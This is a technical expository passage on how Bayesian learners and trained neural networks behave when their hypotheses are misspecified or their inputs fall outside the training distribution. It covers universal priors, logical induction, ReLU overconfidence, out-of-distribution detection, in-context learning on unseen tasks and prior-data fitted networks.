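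With SafeBayes, the statistician doesn't need to guess the amount of corruption, but has to repeat the whole calculation for every candidate exponent. If the model is right and SafeBayes still selects an exponent below 1, the learner learns more slowly than it could. SafeBayes wouldn't solve the two-bias coin problem, because it too evaluates hypotheses individually and nothing in it favors keeping a useful mixture.

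A more general approach replaces the log loss itself. Miller and Dunson relate their method to Gibbs posteriors, which have the form

posterior of H ∝ prior of H × exp(−w × total loss of H)

With log loss and w = 1, this is Bayes' rule. In the earlier weather example, log loss made the learner abandon the sharp hypothesis because of rare snow. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the forecast probabilities, limits how much a single snowy day can count. The sharp hypothesis then scores better than the vague one by an average of 0.034 a day, so the posterior converges on it. However, someone has to choose w, and a learner that uses the Brier score gets little warning of snow.

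### A hypothesis for every program

Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from 1964, takes the opposite approach and widens the list as far as a computer could in principle go. It covers every pattern that some computer program can generate. To find the prior probability that a sequence of zeros and ones begins with x, add up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of the program in bits)

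The programs must follow a format in which no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. Some penalty of this kind is unavoidable, because infinitely many hypotheses can't all have the same positive probability. The computable hypotheses are countable, though, so they can all have positive probability, unlike the points on a continuous scale.

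Suppose a learner with this prior sees the alternating sequence 0101…, and the shortest program for printing it is 80 bits longer than one that copies out whatever further bits it contains. The copying program needs one more bit for each digit of a particular sequence, so its weight halves with each digit, as it would for a fair coin. The alternating program needs no more bits, so its weight stays the same. The two have equal weight after 80 digits, and after 100 the alternating program has about a million times more. A pattern that takes 10,000 bits to describe needs about 10,000 bits of evidence, which the learner might never see in practice.

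According to Arbital, universal priors seem never to give a future observation a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They still require a fixed way to encode observations, so a learner can handle a surprise such as a brass key only if its sensors can turn it into zeros and ones.

The larger problem is that nobody can compute M(x). Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all. A computer can produce a rising estimate by running more programs for longer, but nobody can tell how far the estimate remains below M(x).

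Any learner that a computer can run excludes some pattern that a computer can generate, so a better algorithm would not remove every exclusion. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963. For any computable learner, there is a binary sequence in which each digit is the one the learner considers less likely, or 0 if it considers both equally likely. A program can generate this sequence by running the learner. The learner gives each digit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n digits a probability of at most 1/2^n. If the sequence had a positive prior w, the learner would have to give those digits a probability of at least w for every n. But 1/2^n eventually falls below any positive w, so the learner's prior for the sequence must be zero.

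### Non-dogmatism in logical induction

Cromwell's rule exempts logical and mathematical claims, but a learner with limited computing power is uncertain about many of these too. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a computable procedure, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. The probabilities are treated as prices in a market where a share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. A logical inductor is defined by the condition that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

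One consequence is non-dogmatism, which means that a sentence's probability can't tend to zero unless the axioms disprove it. If it did, a trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price fell to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than the dollar, but would accumulate an unlimited number of shares in a sentence that nobody could disprove. The defining condition rules out such opportunities. A similar argument keeps the probability of a sentence that the axioms don't prove from tending to 1.

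Logical inductors can break Cromwell's rule on any particular day. If someone set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, and its later probabilities could recover, unlike a Bayesian learner's.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also lists a stronger property of logical inductors, uniform non-dogmatism. It requires that if a program can generate an endless list of sentences that don't contradict each other, the probability that all of them are true stays above zero. Such a list could describe every toss of a coin, so in the limit logical inductors give a probability above zero to every sequence of tosses that a program can generate. This is consistent with Putnam's argument, because a computer can calculate the probabilities for any given day but not their limits.

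These guarantees apply only in the limit, with no deadline for correcting a bad probability. A logical inductor could assign a true sentence a probability of zero every day for a billion years and still satisfy the definition.

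## What trained networks predict for inputs outside their training data

An input is out-of-distribution if the training distribution would never or almost never produce it. A network with fixed weights doesn't learn from such an input, and training didn't constrain the network's output for it.

### One hundred networks and two inputs

Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks on a task with only two possible inputs, 0 and 1, where the label always equaled the input. The networks had the same architecture and training settings and differed only in their random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. All classified 0 and 1 correctly, but their predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 varied widely from seed to seed.

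When Müller and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs, the predictions in between became much more consistent. With the noise, every input has a positive density, so there is a correct probability for each one:

P(label 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5)))

This rises from 50% at x = 0.5 to 99.3% at x = 0.55. Only about one noisy input in 30,000 falls between 0.4 and 0.6, but a network trained on 1,024 examples per step gets one about every 30 steps.

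The noise also adds an assumption, absent from the original data, that the boundary between the labels lies halfway. If the noise on the 1s had been twice as wide, the boundary would have moved to about 0.35. Müller and colleagues recommend adding to the training data in this way so that the network does not have to extrapolate. They also note that some architectures extend the training data by themselves. For example, a network whose output doesn't depend on an object's position will behave predictably when the object appears somewhere new.

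### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers of this kind become arbitrarily confident along almost every direction away from the origin. The proof is geometric:

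1. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, each class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, with one such function per class in each region.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it moves outwards in a straight line, crosses finitely many regions and then stays in the last one forever.
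3. In that last region, each class's score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless the two fastest-growing scores have the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit.
4. The softmax converts this gap into a confidence that approaches 100%.

Suppose two classes have scores of 2α + 1 and 1.5α + 4 in the last region. The gap is 0.5α − 3, so the network is 88% confident in the first class at α = 10 and 99.9% confident at α = 20. If all scores are divided by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, the network still reaches the same confidence, but at a larger α.

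Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images by larger and larger factors until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. To try to reduce this overconfidence, they added noise images during training, searched near each one for the version that made the network most confident, and penalised that confidence. The table gives the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence.

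| Training images | Standard training | With the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3 × 10^15 |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The theorem doesn't directly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum and the multiplied values usually exceed it. But when Hein and colleagues moved the multiplied images back into the permitted range, the standard networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. With the remedy, the networks were that confident on between 0% and 50% of the images.

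*Exactness at Inference* (2026) still attributes confident and badly wrong predictions outside the training data to this mechanism. However, many current networks, including most transformers, contain layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a layer to a standard size. The scores are then no longer linear within each region, so the 2018 proof does not cover these networks. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, in infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence, a single layer normalisation keeps the output bounded at any distance from the data. Bounded scores can still produce very confident predictions, since with two classes a gap of 10 between the scores gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 99.995%.

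### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a tendency in the other direction. As inputs became stranger, the predictions of many networks moved towards a single constant. This was usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best prediction for a network that must ignore its input:

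f* = the value of f that minimises the average loss L(f, y) over the training labels y

With cross-entropy loss, f* gives each class its frequency in the training data. With squared error, it is the average label.

Kang and colleagues measured how much a test set differed from the training set by training a simple classifier to tell their inputs apart. Across eight datasets, with changes such as photographs to sketches and sharp faces to blurred ones, predictions generally moved closer to the constant that minimizes average training loss as the two sets became easier to tell apart.

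Kang and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a layer works. Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, where most of the signal from training inputs lies. A strange input has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. The researchers measured this shrinkage in several image networks and calculated what the networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero. The result was close to the optimal constant.

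The evidence for transformers is weaker. It comes from one set of product reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the out-of-distribution reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions closer to the constant.

There were also exceptions among the image networks. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to cause errors, the signal grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimated people's ages, predictions drifted towards the constant for blurred faces but not for faces speckled with noise. The network gave the speckled faces higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

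The results of Hein and Kang are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues made the input larger without limit, while the images in Kang's experiments changed in content but kept a normal range of pixel values. Roughly, the gap between two classes' scores is

gap ≈ α × s + b

where s is the gap the input produces at its normal size, b is the contribution of the biases, and α is the multiplier. Suppose b is zero and an ordinary photograph gives s = 8, for a confidence of 99.97%. A sketch of the same object might give s = 0.5, for a confidence of 62%. If somebody multiplied the sketch's pixel values by 20, the gap would be 10 and the confidence 99.995%.

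Hein's measurements on unmodified images fit this account. The network trained on ten classes of photographs was on average 95% confident on new photographs of those classes and 80% confident on house numbers, which is still far too high for a network with no class for numbers. *Exactness at Inference* likewise separates networks whose outputs grow without limit from those whose outputs converge to a constant. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a constant prediction for some networks that learn from examples in the prompt, assuming that their attention treats all the examples almost equally.

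A designer can use the drift by choosing a task for which the constant prediction is cautious. Kang and colleagues gave a network a reward of 1 for a correct classification, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. The predictions of a network trained to predict these rewards therefore drift towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. In the experiments, the network abstained more often as the images differed more from the training data. A standard classifier almost never abstained, and earned much less on the images that differed most.

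Without a design like this, the constant prediction may be far from cautious. If 95% of the scans in a medical training set were healthy, a network that drifts towards the class frequencies will predict a 95% chance that a scan is healthy, even when the scan is unlike any in its training data.

### Whether Bayesian networks do better

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many weight settings drawn from a posterior distribution. This should help with inputs unlike the training data, because settings that agree on the training data can disagree elsewhere, as the 100 small networks did. When they disagree, averaging them gives a less confident prediction.

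Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, showed that the average can also be much less accurate than a single network with the most probable weights, which is roughly what ordinary training finds. They sampled from the posterior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is very slow but accurate. On clean photographs, the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate than the single network, but on the most heavily pixelated ones its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69%. In a test on foggy handwritten digits, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90%.

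In the standard set of handwritten digits, many pixels near the edge are black (zero) in every training image. The weights attached to these pixels are always multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior is the same as their prior. The Bayesian network draws them at random from that prior, while the single network sets them to their most probable value, which is usually zero.

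This makes no difference until a test image has brighter edges. Suppose 100 edge pixels rise from 0 to 0.5 and the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each unit in the first layer then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of

√100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The single network receives no extra random contributions. Averaging over many draws would cancel these contributions in a model that is linear in its weights, but it doesn't in a network with ReLU units, because they cut off negative values. A unit whose input would otherwise have been zero now has an average output of about 0.2.

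Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, even if every pixel varies. They tested this by adding noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The noise badly hurt the Bayesian average but had almost no effect on the single network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation hurt both about equally.

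One could defend the Bayesian network because nothing in the data showed whether the edge pixels mattered. The single network did better because it ignored them, which was right for fog and noise, but ignoring an input could be disastrous if it were a warning light that had never come on during training. On this view, the fault is in the prior, which treated edge pixels as no less likely to matter than central ones.

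Izmailov and colleagues therefore propose a prior that keeps first-layer weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This prior made Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles in most of their tests, though the single network still did better on photographs with altered contrast. Ensembles mostly avoid the problem without a special prior, because ordinary training pushes each member's unused weights towards zero.

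Researchers still disagree about how much Bayesian averaging helps. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) lists better robustness to out-of-distribution inputs as an advantage of Bayesian networks, while *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) says it is unsettled whether approximate averaging reliably helps. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found that ensembles of Bayesian networks did better than ordinary ensembles on out-of-distribution measures, but did worse on familiar data once the ensembles were large enough.

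Other recent work changes the prior or the posterior. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, use a prior that depends on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty increases with distance from the training data. A doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), varies the weights only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the predictions on the training data unchanged. If the prediction for a new input changes a lot under these variations, the training data did not determine it. The thesis reports state-of-the-art detection of out-of-distribution inputs with this method. The directions it uses are much the same as the unconstrained directions that caused problems for Izmailov's networks. Random variation along them can make an averaged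 prediction worse but still help identify unreliable predictions, so a designer could take the prediction from a single network and use the variation only to decide whether to trust it.

### Why likelihood is a poor test for strangeness

Another approach is to detect strange inputs before they reach the classifier. A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, so it can be used to reject any input to which it gives a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this method can fail completely. The table shows some of their results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

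| Model trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | New photographs of the same kind | 3.46 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.39 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | Images of a single colour | 0.59 |
| Pictures of clothing | New pictures of clothing | 2.96 |
| Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

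The model trained on photographs assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on, by about 3,300 bits per image of 3,072 pixel values. Three types of generative model showed the same problem, and averaging five models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to photographs.

A likelihood of this kind is a density, and in high dimensions the density can be highest where samples almost never fall. For 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest when all of them are zero, where it is about e^1536 times the density at a typical sample. But the squares of the numbers in a sample add up to about 3,072, give or take 78, so a sample is almost never close to all zeros.

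The pixels in the house-number images have roughly the same average values as those in the photographs but vary less, so Nalisnick and colleagues say that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs' distribution. For a restricted type of model, they derived an approximation in which the gap in likelihood between the two sets of images is a positive multiple of their difference in variance, whatever the model's weights. This explains why averaging several models made no difference. As the approximation also predicts, making photographs greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood.

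*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several fixes proposed since, including correcting for an image's complexity and testing for typicality, which means rejecting inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. A typicality test would catch the all-zeros sample, but not a strange input with a normal likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also treats raw likelihood as unreliable. It uses a model that turns random noise into images, runs it backwards on a new image, and tests whether the result looks like ordinary noise.

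A better generative model is not necessarily better at detecting inputs unlike its training data. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) finds that partly trained models detect such inputs as well as fully trained ones, and usually better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that deliberately making a simple model fit its training data less well steadily improved detection, and that the Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, could fail catastrophically at it.

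Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that likelihood fails to identify unfamiliar images because it is computed from pixels. They instead pass each image through a pretrained encoder, a network that summarises its content as a list of numbers, and measure the likelihood of that summary. With a good enough model of the summaries, this performs as well as the best other methods. But the encoder was also trained on particular data, and if its summary leaves out whatever makes an image unusual, the likelihood cannot be used to detect it.

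## In-context learning on tasks outside the pretraining distribution

A network with fixed weights can adapt to examples in its prompt, although it cannot learn from one strange image. If the Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning is right, no number of examples should let it infer a task that was missing from pretraining.

Researchers can't check this exactly on a large language model, because they can't write down the distribution of tasks in its training text. Instead, they train small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on sequences generated from a distribution they choose. They then compare the transformer's prediction after each example with that of an ideal Bayesian whose prior is the same distribution.

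### Regression from a finite list of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on linear regression. Each task is a list of eight numbers, w. A prompt holds up to 16 examples from one task. In each example, x is a list of eight random numbers and y is w·x plus noise with variance 0.25. The transformer predicts each y from its x and the earlier examples.

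The researchers drew M tasks from a standard normal distribution, and each pretraining sequence used one of them. For the test, they drew new tasks from the same distribution. A new task is almost certainly not one of the original M, so a Bayesian whose prior includes only those M tasks assigns it zero probability.

That Bayesian is the first of two reference predictors. It predicts with a weighted average of the listed tasks:

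ŵ = sum over i of (weight of task i) × wᵢ

weight of task i ∝ exp( − sum of squared errors of task i on the examples / 2σ² )

Here σ² is the noise variance. This predictor has the lowest possible pretraining loss, so perfect training would produce it. The second reference is a Bayesian whose prior is the whole normal distribution, which amounts to ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X holds one example's inputs, y holds the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits the examples while pulling the coefficients slightly towards zero, and this pull matters less as examples accumulate.

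Suppose, for example, that there is one input, the list contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the true slope is 0.4. After four examples at x = 1 with an average output of 0.4, ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.38. The list-based Bayesian assigns odds of about 360,000 to one to slope 1 over slope −1, so its estimate is 1.00. More examples would bring the ridge estimate closer to 0.4, but the Bayesian estimate would stay at 1.00.

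With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformer's error closely matched the list-based Bayesian's, very low on listed tasks and high on new ones. With longer lists, the transformer did better than the Bayesian on new tasks and worse on listed ones. Raventós and colleagues then kept each list fixed and trained on more sequences from it, which one would expect to bring the transformer closer to the list-based Bayesian.

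| Tasks on the list | Performance on new tasks | Effect of more training on the same list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to about 2^6 (64) | As poor as the list-based Bayesian | Moves towards the list-based Bayesian |
| 2^10 to 2^14 (1,024 to 16,384) | Between the two references | Moves away from ridge regression |
| 2^15 (32,768) or more | About as good as ridge regression | Moves towards ridge regression |

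At a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 pretraining tasks, more training on the same tasks switches from worsening the transformer's performance on new tasks to improving it. Above the threshold, the transformer solves new tasks because it fails to reach the Bayesian optimum for its pretraining tasks.

The 32,768 listed tasks covered the space of possible tasks only sparsely. In eight dimensions, a typical new task is about 0.9 away from the nearest listed one, roughly a third of the new task vector's length. With this many tasks, the list-based Bayesian was still much worse than ridge regression. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only doubled each time, from about 2^14 to 2^15 and 2^16, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension.

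Training a smaller transformer for four times as long did not move its threshold, which lay between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. Raventós and colleagues ran this test because the standard run included only about 3,900 sequences from each task at the threshold, so training might have stopped too early. With short lists, the smaller transformer first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards the list-based Bayesian. The step at which it turned back was roughly proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks in the list, so doubling the list delayed the turn by about 40%. Beyond about 2^10 tasks, it had not turned back after two million steps, although the pattern predicted a much earlier turn. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that a finite run with a falling learning rate can't settle what unlimited training would do.

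The transformer may also be unable to store so many tasks precisely. A Bayesian with a blurred list, where each task is a small cloud instead of a point, does better on new tasks than one with the exact list. The transformer did better still, even when the researchers chose the best amount of blurring. Capacity still seems to play some part, since making the small transformer deeper or wider raised its threshold, although widening the larger one did not. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold. It is plausible that training finds a short general procedure more easily than one that weighs up tens of thousands of separate tasks, but the experiments don't establish this.

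### Tasks outside a spherical cap

The new tasks in that experiment were scattered among the old ones, but Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left out a whole region. Each of their tasks was a vector of ten numbers with length 1, which can be treated as a direction or a point on a sphere. Pretraining tasks came only from a cap, which contains every direction within some angle of a fixed one. A cap of 90 degrees is half the sphere, and a cap of 180 degrees is all of it. The researchers pretrained transformers with 50 examples per prompt, then tested them on tasks at every distance from the centre of the cap, up to almost the opposite point.

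Without noise, transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including on directions absent from pretraining. With a noise variance of 0.25, this shift happened at about 135 degrees.

An ideal Bayesian couldn't do this. Its estimate is an average over tasks, each weighted by its prior and its likelihood:

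ŵ = ∫ w × p(w) × likelihood(w) dw / ∫ p(w) × likelihood(w) dw

Since p(w) is zero outside the cap, tasks there never get any weight. The estimate is an average of points on the cap, so it can lie inside the sphere. Goddard and colleagues are therefore slightly wrong to conclude that it must stay in the cap; they also conclude that the best it can do is pick the permitted task closest to the true one. For a 120-degree cap, the estimate can be anywhere inside the sphere on the cap's side of a flat cut through the cap's edge. If the true task is directly opposite the centre of the cap, the closest permitted task is 1 unit away, but the closest possible estimate is only 0.5 away. The Bayesian's expected squared error on that task is therefore at least 0.25, instead of 1, which is still far more than the error of the transformers trained on wide caps.

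The formula is also undefined when there is no noise. After ten examples, only the true task fits the data exactly, so every task in the cap has zero likelihood and the estimate is 0/0, as with the blue ball. The closest permitted task is then a reasonable substitute, since it is roughly what a Bayesian would estimate if the noise were very small.

In ten dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the surface even though it leaves out everything within 60 degrees of the opposite point. A 135-degree cap covers more than 99%. Knowing that tasks come from only that 94% improves prediction by less than a tenth of a bit per prompt, so pretraining put little pressure on the transformer to learn where the cap ended. This can't be the whole explanation, because Goddard and colleagues also found the change near 120 degrees in three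 dimensions, where a cap of that size covers only 75% of the surface. Using 2, 3 or 10 layers didn't move it either. Transformers trained on a 45-degree cap, which covers less than 1% of the surface in ten dimensions, already had some success outside it.

Transformers trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares when the prompt contained few examples from inside the cap, because they had learned where the answer was likely to be. Those trained on wide caps performed much like least squares.

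Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 transformers, varying both the cap size and the number of pretraining tasks. With few tasks, the transformers failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they succeeded only inside it. They needed both a wide cap and many tasks to succeed everywhere.

In both studies, then, the trained network did not always exclude tasks missing from its training data. Above the thresholds, the transformers' predictions resemble those of a Bayesian with a wider prior than the one that generated their data. This doesn't mean that anything inside the network corresponds to a prior, and Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would reproduce their results. The new tasks were also of the same kind as the old ones. Goddard and colleagues note that earlier researchers found failures after other changes, such as when the inputs came from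 a new distribution or the new tasks were orthogonal to all the old ones.

### New kinds of function

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* by testing transformers on unfamiliar types of function. They trained one transformer on linear functions of 20 inputs, another on weighted sums of squared inputs, and a third on small neural networks, then tested each on all three types. Given enough examples of an unfamiliar type, each transformer's error approached that of a model of its own pretraining type fitted to the same examples by gradient descent.

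A transformer trained on linear functions gives roughly the best linear fit to whatever it sees. This is useless for a sum of squares, because the best linear fit has a slope of zero when the inputs are symmetric around zero. The transformer's error also peaked sharply when the number of examples equaled the number of input variables, as it does in linear regression. Pretraining on more varied tasks of the same type didn't help.

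Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning finds a near-optimal solution within the pretraining task space. This seems to contradict Goddard and colleagues because the two papers define that space differently. Wang and colleagues include any new linear function, while Goddard and colleagues exclude those beyond the cap. Both results make sense if pretraining on sufficiently varied linear tasks produces a general procedure for linear regression. Such a procedure works on linear tasks absent from pretraining and gives a linear answer to everything else, much as a misspecified Bayesian settles on the closest hypothesis it has.

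The same limit applied to an ability that looks like learning something new. Language models can classify reviews using meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" after a few examples. Wang and colleagues found that training small transformers on a wide range of labels produced this ability. The transformers could handle a new label by finding a similar example in the prompt and copying its label. But they failed when the researchers replaced the underlying linear function with a quadratic one, even though the correct label was almost always in the prompt.

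In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured a similar limit. Their sequences used 64 symbols, each standing for a row and a column in an 8-by-8 grid. The next row depended only on the current row, and the next column only on the current column. The transition probabilities were new in every sequence, so the transformer couldn't memorise them and could only learn the structure that all the sequences shared.

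For the test, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the 64 labels. Rows and columns, as the training grid defined them, no longer moved independently. An ideal Bayesian with the training prior can only fit two independent processes, so in the long run its extra loss per symbol, compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, settles at

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where U and V are the current row and column, U′ and V′ are the next ones, and H is the average uncertainty in bits. The formula measures the information that is lost by treating the two as independent.

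| Test sequences | Limit from the formula | Bayesian after 1,024 symbols | Transformer after 1,024 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less predictable | 0.966 bits | 1.039 bits | 1.040 bits |
| More predictable | 2.237 bits | 2.299 bits | 2.309 bits |

The transformer's error almost exactly matched that of the misspecified Bayesian. A learner that treated the 64 symbols as an ordinary Markov chain could eventually eliminate this error, but it would have to estimate 4,032 probabilities, which takes far more than 1,024 symbols. The test therefore doesn't show whether a transformer with a much longer prompt would stop using the grid.

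In another test, Feder and Urbanke replaced both sets of transition probabilities after 256 symbols. The ideal Bayesian assumes that they never change, so it keeps using outdated evidence in its forecasts. After 1,024 symbols, it was still predicted to need 0.345 extra bits per symbol, and the transformer needed 0.350.

These transformers stayed close to their Bayesian optimum, whereas those of Raventós and colleagues diverged from theirs. This is probably because the optimum for a fixed list of tasks requires knowing every task on it, while the optimum for constantly changing sources is itself a general procedure. Feder and Urbanke expect transformers to diverge from the optimum when pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable family. They tested only transformers with up to 26 million weights and caution that a loss similar to the optimum's doesn't prove that a transformer computes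 a posterior.

### The sloped-sine dispute

Researchers also disagree about whether a transformer can combine two families of functions it learned separately. Steve Yadlowsky, Lyric Doshi and Nilesh Tripuraneni argued in 2023 that transformers are good at choosing among the families in their pretraining data but have no special ability to go beyond them. Goddard and colleagues summarise this work as showing that transformers largely failed when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, even after varied pretraining.

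Müller and colleagues responded with a counterexample. They trained a transformer on flat sine waves and on straight lines with various slopes, but never on a sloped sine wave. When they gave it examples from a slightly sloped sine wave, it predicted a slightly sloped sine wave.

A network trained on waves and lines can predict a curve that rises and oscillates at once without going beyond its prior. The exact posterior makes a similar prediction because it averages over waves and lines, and a sum of the two can have both features. Averaging can also remove a pattern. When Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on sine waves of a single wavelength and tested it on another wavelength, it predicted an almost flat line. The exact posterior did too, because it still gave weight to different sideways shifts of the wave, and these cancelled out when averaged.

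With more examples from the sloped wave, the exact posterior concentrates on hypotheses that individually fit the data better, but its forecast gets worse. The transformer continued to predict a sloped wave, even though its training had included prompts of the same length. Müller and colleagues classify this as an error in approximating the posterior, although the prediction kept the shape of the true function. Their Bayesian explanation therefore accounts for the transformer's success only when it has few examples.

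The counterexample shows that a transformer can combine two families, at least when the combination is close to both. As the slope increased, the eight best networks all overestimated the size of the wave compared with the exact posterior, so Yadlowsky and colleagues could well be right about larger departures from the pretraining data.

### When the examples become improbable

Müller and colleagues found that a network's predictions can depart from the posterior well before the data reach the edge of the prior's support. They tested the transformer trained on single steps on data whose levels were increasingly far apart, and so increasingly improbable under the prior. At first its predictions followed the exact posterior, but as the data became less probable, they shifted to something close to nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the output of the example whose input is closest to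 the new one.

None of these prompts was impossible, because the step functions came with normally distributed noise, which gives every possible set of outputs a positive density. But even the longest training runs used only about 26 million data sets, so a type of data set with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly never have occurred. An exact Bayesian treats such data like any other, but the network would have had no training on them.

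The fallback was arguably sensible here, because nearest-neighbour prediction can follow a curve that no single step resembles. But the training loss did not select this fallback for such data, and another architecture might behave differently.

The architecture can also cause errors on ordinary data. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on coins whose probability of heads ranged from 1% to 99%. If every toss so far has landed heads, the exact forecast of another head rises from about 66% after one toss to 91% after ten, but the transformer's forecast stayed the same however many tosses it saw. This type of transformer ignores the order of the examples and combines them by taking weighted averages, and the average of ten identical examples is the same as one of them. Feder and Urbanke's transformers, which process tosses in order, followed the exact forecasts closely.

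### Networks that replace Bayesian calculation

The transformers that Müller and colleagues trained are prior-data fitted networks. Their designers choose a prior, generate millions of artificial data sets from it, and train a network to predict the missing outputs. People now use such networks on real tables, such as medical or business records. The approach is a form of amortised inference, in which the heavy computation happens once, during training, and each new data set then needs only a single pass through the network.

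The usual alternative to an amortised network is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from the posterior for each data set separately. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, explain why the two methods fail differently when real data don't resemble the simulations. If an MCMC run converges, it returns the correct posterior for the assumed model, however bad the model is. An amortised network may instead return a result that depends on its training data and architecture and may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the model. The user then has both a wrong model and a wrong posterior for that model.

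Checking the network on more simulated data doesn't reveal this problem, because those data come from the same model as the training data. Kühmichel and colleagues instead recommend comparing the network's internal summary of the real data with its summaries of simulated data. If the real summary is far outside the usual range, the user has a warning. Bayes' rule itself offers another check, since for every parameter value θ,

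log P(data) = log P(data | θ) + log P(θ) − log P(θ | data)

The left side doesn't depend on θ, so if the network's posterior makes the right side vary with θ, the posterior is wrong. This check doesn't require the true θ. Designers can also train the network to keep the right side constant. Other remedies include adding outliers to the simulations, which loses some accuracy on clean data, and reweighting the network's samples afterwards, if the likelihood is available.

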